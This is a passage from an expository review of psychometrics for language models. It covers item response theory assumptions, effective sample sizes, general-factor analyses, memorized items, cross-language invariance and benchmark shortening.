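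This supports using simulated answers to plan a pilot and to supplement a small one. A board could drop draft items that look far too easy or too hard, then choose a sensible range of difficulty from the rest before trying them on people. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends similar uses for medical items, where the correlations it found were too low for predictions to replace a pilot. It suggests using the predictions to flag items for review and to supplement calibration data when human answers are scarce.

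Decisions that depend on absolute difficulty, such as assembling two equally hard versions of a test, require at least some items with known human difficulty to correct the overall level of the predictions. Even then, the correction may not work equally well for easy and hard items. WestEd's *NCSA Response Prediction* (2026), a presentation for American state testing programs, reports that predicted difficulties were too low, especially for difficult open-ended items.

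Simulated answers are not yet good enough to identify items that discriminate poorly, because even training on millions of answers produced a correlation of only 0.31. A board would also need real answers from its weakest students to decide whether a test suits them, because those students are the ones most often missing from a simulated group.

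## Whether the theory's assumptions hold for language models

An item response analysis treats each row of answers as a separate respondent from one population, whether the rows come from a thousand pupils, a thousand language-model personas, or six chatbots run 20 times each. It also assumes that a single ability explains which items each respondent gets right. These assumptions are only roughly true of people. Some of them fail badly for language models, though researchers can fix several of the failures.

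### What counts as one respondent

In a school exam, the respondents are pupils, and the population might be all the eighth graders in a country. Researchers testing language models have used several kinds of respondent, and ability varies for a different reason within each kind.

| Respondent | Why some respondents are abler than others |
|---|---|
| A network trained for the study | The researchers gave it more data or fewer wrong labels |
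| A released model | It is larger or newer, or its developer trained it better |
| One run of a model | Chance |
| A persona | The prompt describes a more capable person |

A model's option probabilities are a separate case. When they stand for a whole class, the temperature setting determines how varied that class looks.

The choice of population affects what an ability estimate means. A pupil one standard deviation above average is ahead of about 84 percent of pupils. No researcher set how widely pupils' abilities vary, whereas Lalor, Wu and Yu chose the spread of abilities in their artificial crowd. If they had corrupted fewer labels in the other networks' training data, the same LSTM would have had a lower estimated ability.

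Runs of one model may not differ in ability. If they did, a run that got one question right would be more likely to get others right. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for this pattern in 12 sets of 30 to 100 runs of small models, with a new random seed for every answer, and did not find it. For Llama 3 8B, the test would almost certainly have detected even a weak tendency. This casts doubt on the spread of ability that Liu, Bhandari and Pardos measured within each of their six models, which was between 0.29 and 0.58 logits. On a 20-item test, estimates for equally able respondents vary by about half a logit anyway.

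It seems best to count a trained model together with its prompt and settings as one respondent, and to treat repeated runs as repeated measurements of it. A new persona makes a new respondent, but one that has much in common with the model's other personas. Researchers should name the population, which is the set of respondents their conclusions are about. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) come close to doing so in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, where they tested about 100 of a public leaderboard's top instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

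Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should justify this choice instead of making it case by case, and they ask what a representative sample of models would be. The leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from very few pretrained ones. The population of models also changes much more from year to year than a population of eighth graders does, so a scale calibrated on today's models may soon be out of date.

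### How many independent respondents there are

Counting each run as a respondent makes a sample look much larger than it is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this pseudoreplication and compares it to counting one participant's answers to 40 sentences as 40 participants. A standard formula gives the number of independent respondents that would provide the same precision:

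$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same model on an item. The denominator is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters.

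The correlation ρ is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between models. If three of six models get an item right 95 percent of the time and the other three get it right 5 percent of the time, the variance between models is 0.2025 and the total variance is 0.25, so ρ is 0.81.

Six models with 20 runs each give 120 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same model (ρ) is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.8, or 16.2, and the effective sample size is 120/16.2, or about 7. For an item that half the runs get right, the standard error of the success rate is then 18 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for 120 independent respondents.

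Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 per model would raise the effective sample size only from 7.4 to 7.5, whereas adding a seventh model with 20 runs would raise it to 8.6. This formula applies to conclusions about models in general, so the 120 runs are still useful for conclusions about these six models alone.

Different models aren't fully independent of each other either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

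Some of this agreement is harmless, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two strangers would agree more often than chance. The differences between pairs of models are better evidence. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. On the smaller one, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, so for most purposes they count as one respondent. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

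*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five different models classifying software were equivalent to only 1.6 independent evaluations. This estimate is probably too low, because the calculation counts all agreement as dependence, including agreement on right answers. By this method, five perfect classifiers working separately would count as one.

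Even a modest correlation between models in the same family can make the effective sample much smaller when families are large. The 183 transformers in the study by Laverghetta and colleagues came from ten families. If the correlation between any two members of a family were 0.3, the 183 would provide about as much information as 30 independent models, roughly the number of people in the study (27).

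One remedy is to resample whole families of models when calculating margins of error. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing 54 models from 23 families with people on 13 tasks from cognitive psychology. Researchers can also keep only one model from each group of near-duplicates and check whether the result still holds.

### Whether one ability is enough

The theory's usual formulas have a single θ, so respondents who do well on one kind of problem should tend to do well on others. Researchers commonly check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance between respondents, called the first component. For people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in a set of mental tests, and psychologists call it g, for general intelligence.

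Studies that have looked for a similar factor in language models include Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Their methods differ somewhat, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

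| Study | Models | Tests | Variance due to the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variance that the tests share) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

A single scale therefore looks easier to defend for models than for people. But the percentage depends heavily on how much the respondents differ. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

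$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

With five tests, a share of 50 percent means r = 0.375, and a share of 90 percent means r = 0.875. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated part specific to the test. If the standard deviation of the general ability becomes 3.4 times as large and nothing else changes, the share rises from 50 to 90 percent. The 19 models that Krakauer analyzed vary a great deal, from Llama 2 70B to o1-preview.

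The main factor in language models' scores may also have a cause that has no equivalent among adults taking a test. If children aged 5 to 15 took tests of spelling, arithmetic and long jump, their scores would have a strong first component that mostly reflected age. Size could have the same effect among language models. Kearns found that a model's number of parameters accounted for 47 percent of the variation in the main factor, and concluded that the factor is a proxy for size.

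"Proxy" seems a little strong when half the variation remains. Once Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Other factors could also explain the correlation. Krakauer points out that later models tend to be better at everything, that developers train models on overlapping text, and that laboratories optimize for known benchmarks. All of this would make scores rise together without any ability resembling human g.

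Hou and colleagues also found a main factor closely tied to model size, but larger models were not consistently closer to people. Scores on tasks that psychologists group together, such as tests of working memory, predicted one another no better than scores on randomly grouped tasks did. It is hard to say whether people differ from models in this respect, because no human sample took all 13 tasks. The largest set of tasks taken by the same people was five, in a sample of 345.

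Krakauer reports that the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92 to 64 percent when reasoning models arrived. This could mean that models are becoming more specialized, but the later figure comes from four models and four benchmarks. With a sample that small, the first component would explain roughly 60 percent of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

Personas may also seem to have one trait because they lack the quirks that make a real person agree with one statement and reject a similar one. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes simulated survey respondents whose answers merged scales that are distinct in people. Their internal consistency (Cronbach's α) was higher than the human value in 79 percent of comparisons. The paper's explanation is that simulated respondents vary too little. But a narrower range of the trait would, on its own, lower α,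 so missing quirks seem a more likely explanation.

### Local independence

A language model may violate local independence even if it starts afresh on each question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that two items can both depend on a skill or habit that the single ability leaves out. Total scores can hide this dependence between particular items.

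Ali found such a habit in the answers of 24 models to 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. After accounting for one skill, Ali found a second pattern that depended on the letter of the correct answer. The main cause was one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" 81 percent of the time and so did well on questions where A was right. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the pattern moved with the letters and hardly followed the questions.

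The remedy is to ask each question four times, moving the correct option to a different letter each time, and to count the question as right only if all four answers are right. A model that guesses with fixed letter preferences then has at most a 1 in 256 chance of getting a question right. With this scoring, only a borderline excess of structure remained, and Ali traced it largely to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

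One skill thus describes these answers fairly well, but this is limited evidence for a single ability because the test can miss a weaker second skill. Ali simulated data with a second skill that affected only the science and mathematics questions. The test nearly always detected this skill when it was as strong as the first, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong.

The testing procedure can also make answers depend on one another. When all the questions in a run share a random seed, a draw that favors the letter B can favor it on many questions at once. Using a separate seed for each answer prevents this. Using the same worked examples in every prompt has a similar effect to sharing a seed, partly because some models copy the examples' answer letters. Uploading a whole test in one file, as Zeinfeld and colleagues did, can also let the answer to one question influence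 the next.

### Items seen in training

If a model's training text included an item and its answer, the model may get the item right whatever its ability. Suppose a test has 40 Rasch items with a difficulty of 0, and a model with an ability of 0 has memorized ten of them. It should get those ten right and about half of the other 30, for a total of about 25. Its estimated ability will then be ln(25/15), or about 0.51 logits, instead of 0.

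Memorization distorts the item parameters as well when researchers calibrate on models. If a share q of the models has memorized an item, and memorizing is unrelated to ability, the chance of a right answer at ability θ becomes

$$P' = q + (1-q)\left[c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}\right]$$

If a fraction q of the models have memorized an item, the item still follows a three-parameter curve with the same difficulty and discrimination, but its guessing parameter rises from c to q + (1 − q)c. For example, if 40 percent of the models have memorized a four-option item, its guessing parameter rises from 0.25 to 0.55.

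An unusually high guessing parameter could therefore be a sign that models saw the item in training. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed PSN-IRT, which estimates the parameters with neural networks, and applied it to 12 models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Many items had very high guessing parameters, which they take as a warning of such exposure.

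They did not check this against any training data, and the estimates are too uncertain to settle it. PSN-IRT fits four parameters per item from only 12 answers. The guessing parameter depends mostly on the weakest respondents, and only four of the models were weak. Even if those four guessed blindly on all 14,042 MMLU questions, at least three of them would get the same question right about 700 times. Implausible wrong options or a preference for certain letters would also raise the parameter.

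Some kinds of exposure leave no such trace. An item that every model has memorized looks easy, and one that only the newer, more capable models have memorized seems to discriminate well. Answers to several items from the same web page may be right or wrong together, which breaks local independence.

The safest remedy is to use unpublished items. Sühr and colleagues mention another option for researchers who can train the models themselves. They can hold the training data constant, or train every model on the same kind of task before testing, so that all are similarly prepared.

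### The case against using human tests

In a 2025 position paper, revised in May 2026, Sühr and colleagues argue that because of problems like these, researchers should stop using scores on human tests as strong evidence that AI systems have human traits, and should develop tests specifically for AI.

One objection to using human tests on language models, called population mismatch, is that the tests' parameters may not apply to models, just as the SAT would not suit young children. A second, construct mismatch, is that the trait a test measures may not exist in a model. Psychologists identified traits such as open-mindedness by studying how people differ, but language models, which lack bodies and social lives, may differ from one another in other ways.

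Item parameters may suit a test-taker from outside the original population, such as a pupil whose country took no part in TIMSS, so being outside it does not by itself rule out applying them to a language model. The items must be invariant, though, and the chemistry items that Zeinfeld and colleagues used clearly were not.

Sühr and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a personality questionnaire 100 times. Open-mindedness explains about 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to an item about being inventive, but about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

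This example is weaker than it looks because its population is repeated runs of one model. If one person could take the questionnaire 100 times and forget it each time, that person's open-mindedness would hardly vary, so it could explain little of the variation in the answers. The low figure doesn't show whether open-mindedness distinguishes models from one another as it does people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

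*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes better evidence from earlier work by Dorner and colleagues. Three models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, and their answers did not fall into the five groups that define the questionnaire's traits in people. It is hard to see how a model's score on such a questionnaire could mean what a person's score means.

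### Which uses survive

Invariance may hold for some items even if it fails for others. A test could then, in principle, link people and models through the items that behave alike for both, which serve as anchors. Psychometricians often accept such partial invariance between human groups. But unless researchers have good reason to trust the anchors, the possibility of partial invariance doesn't justify any existing common scale.

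Researchers can also use human results as a reference without assuming that people and models share a trait. Hou and colleagues do this with a task in which the respondent says whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. People wrongly report a match on 7 percent of ordinary non-matching letters, and models on 33 percent, although the models could still see the earlier letters. This comparison doesn't require assuming that models have a human working memory, and Hou and colleagues avoid treating the scores as measures of memory capacity. The finding that o3 scored higher than about 99 percent of students on Brazil's national exam also holds without assuming a shared trait.

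Passing an exam is good evidence that a person has certain skills the exam doesn't test, because an exam can leave out skills that nearly everyone who passes it already has. A bar exam need not test whether a candidate invents court cases, since few law graduates do. A language model may pass without such skills, so researchers have to check them separately before using its score to predict performance on something else. Sühr and colleagues mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

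Predicting the order of item difficulty requires even less. A predictor only has to correlate with human difficulty on similar items, so even an item's length could be useful. A model's answers or ratings can serve the same purpose, whether or not the model has the ability the test measures. Zhou and colleagues, who simulated students with profiles of fraction skills, note that models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests.

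Construct mismatch is still a reason for caution. If people and models find items hard for different reasons, researchers have less reason to expect a correlation found on one test to carry over to the next, and should check it again for each new subject and each new model.

A score on a human test is therefore not enough to show that a model has a human trait, or how much of it the model has. A model with the same score as a student also may not have the student's other skills. The argument doesn't count against direct comparisons of performance or tested predictions of difficulty. Sühr and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they write that comparing performance on human tests can offer valuable insights into what models can do.

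### Calibrating on models alone

Item response theory can also describe language models without any human answers. Ability then means a position among the models in the study, so neither a human population nor a human trait comes into it. PSN-IRT is an example. Its formula adds a fourth parameter, d, to the usual three:

$$P(\text{right}) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Zhou, Huang and colleagues call d the feasibility, meaning the highest chance of a right answer that even the most able model can reach. It should be low for an item with an unclear question or a wrong answer key. They found low values in two sets of hard science questions, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, and blame flawed questions. But if none of 12 models solves an item, it could equally be a good item that was too hard for all of them, so we can't use the data to tell a low d from a high difficulty, b.

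PSN-IRT is more convincing as a way to shorten benchmarks. The researchers selected the 1,000 items that were most informative about ability and used them to rank the stronger models. The rank correlation with human preferences was 0.90, compared with 0.24 for the full set of items. These values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, in which the full set orders eight of the 21 pairs differently from human preferences and the selected items order only one differently. The gain is large, but the researchers selected the items using the same models' answers, so it needs checking on new models.

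Invariance can fail even when only models are compared, since items may work differently for different models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training in law would raise a model's total score, but it would be odd to say that its general intelligence had risen.

Translating a benchmark directly tests whether item parameters stay the same when the content does. Dhar and colleagues fitted separate item response models to translated versions of two benchmarks, one with 250 arithmetic word problems in 11 languages and the other with 400 MMLU questions in seven. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of languages under the three-parameter model.

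| Parameter | Arithmetic | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Difficulty carries over moderately well between languages, but discrimination hardly carries over at all, much as in the comparisons between people and models. Noise doesn't seem to fully explain the differences between languages, because when Dhar and colleagues split the models into halves and fitted each half separately, the two sets of parameters for each language agreed well. Under the Rasch model, agreement on difficulty in arithmetic ranged from 0.72 between German and Russian to 0.19 between French and Telugu.

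They then tested each item for differential item functioning relative to English. On average, 48 percent of the arithmetic problems and 32 percent of the MMLU questions had shifted significantly in difficulty, beyond any overall difference between the languages. Swahili had the highest rates, at 63 percent in arithmetic and 69 percent on MMLU. Across all the tested arithmetic problems, the average shift was 1.14 logits, enough to lower a 50 percent chance of success to about 24 percent or raise it to about 76 percent.

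Here, a third to a half of the items worked differently even though the same models answered what was meant to be the same question. A failure of invariance between people and chatbots is therefore not, by itself, a sign that they think in fundamentally different ways.

Simpler methods worked best for choosing a shorter test. On MMLU, Dhar and colleagues used item parameters from one language to select half of the questions, then ranked models not used in the calibration by their scores on those questions in another language. This ranking correlated with the full-test ranking at 0.88 under the Rasch model, 0.78 under the two-parameter model and 0.73 under the three-parameter model. Selecting questions by plain accuracy did as well as the Rasch model because the two rank items identically.

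The exact rates of differential functioning depend on which items are used as anchors. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, so they would not have detected a shift common to all of those items.
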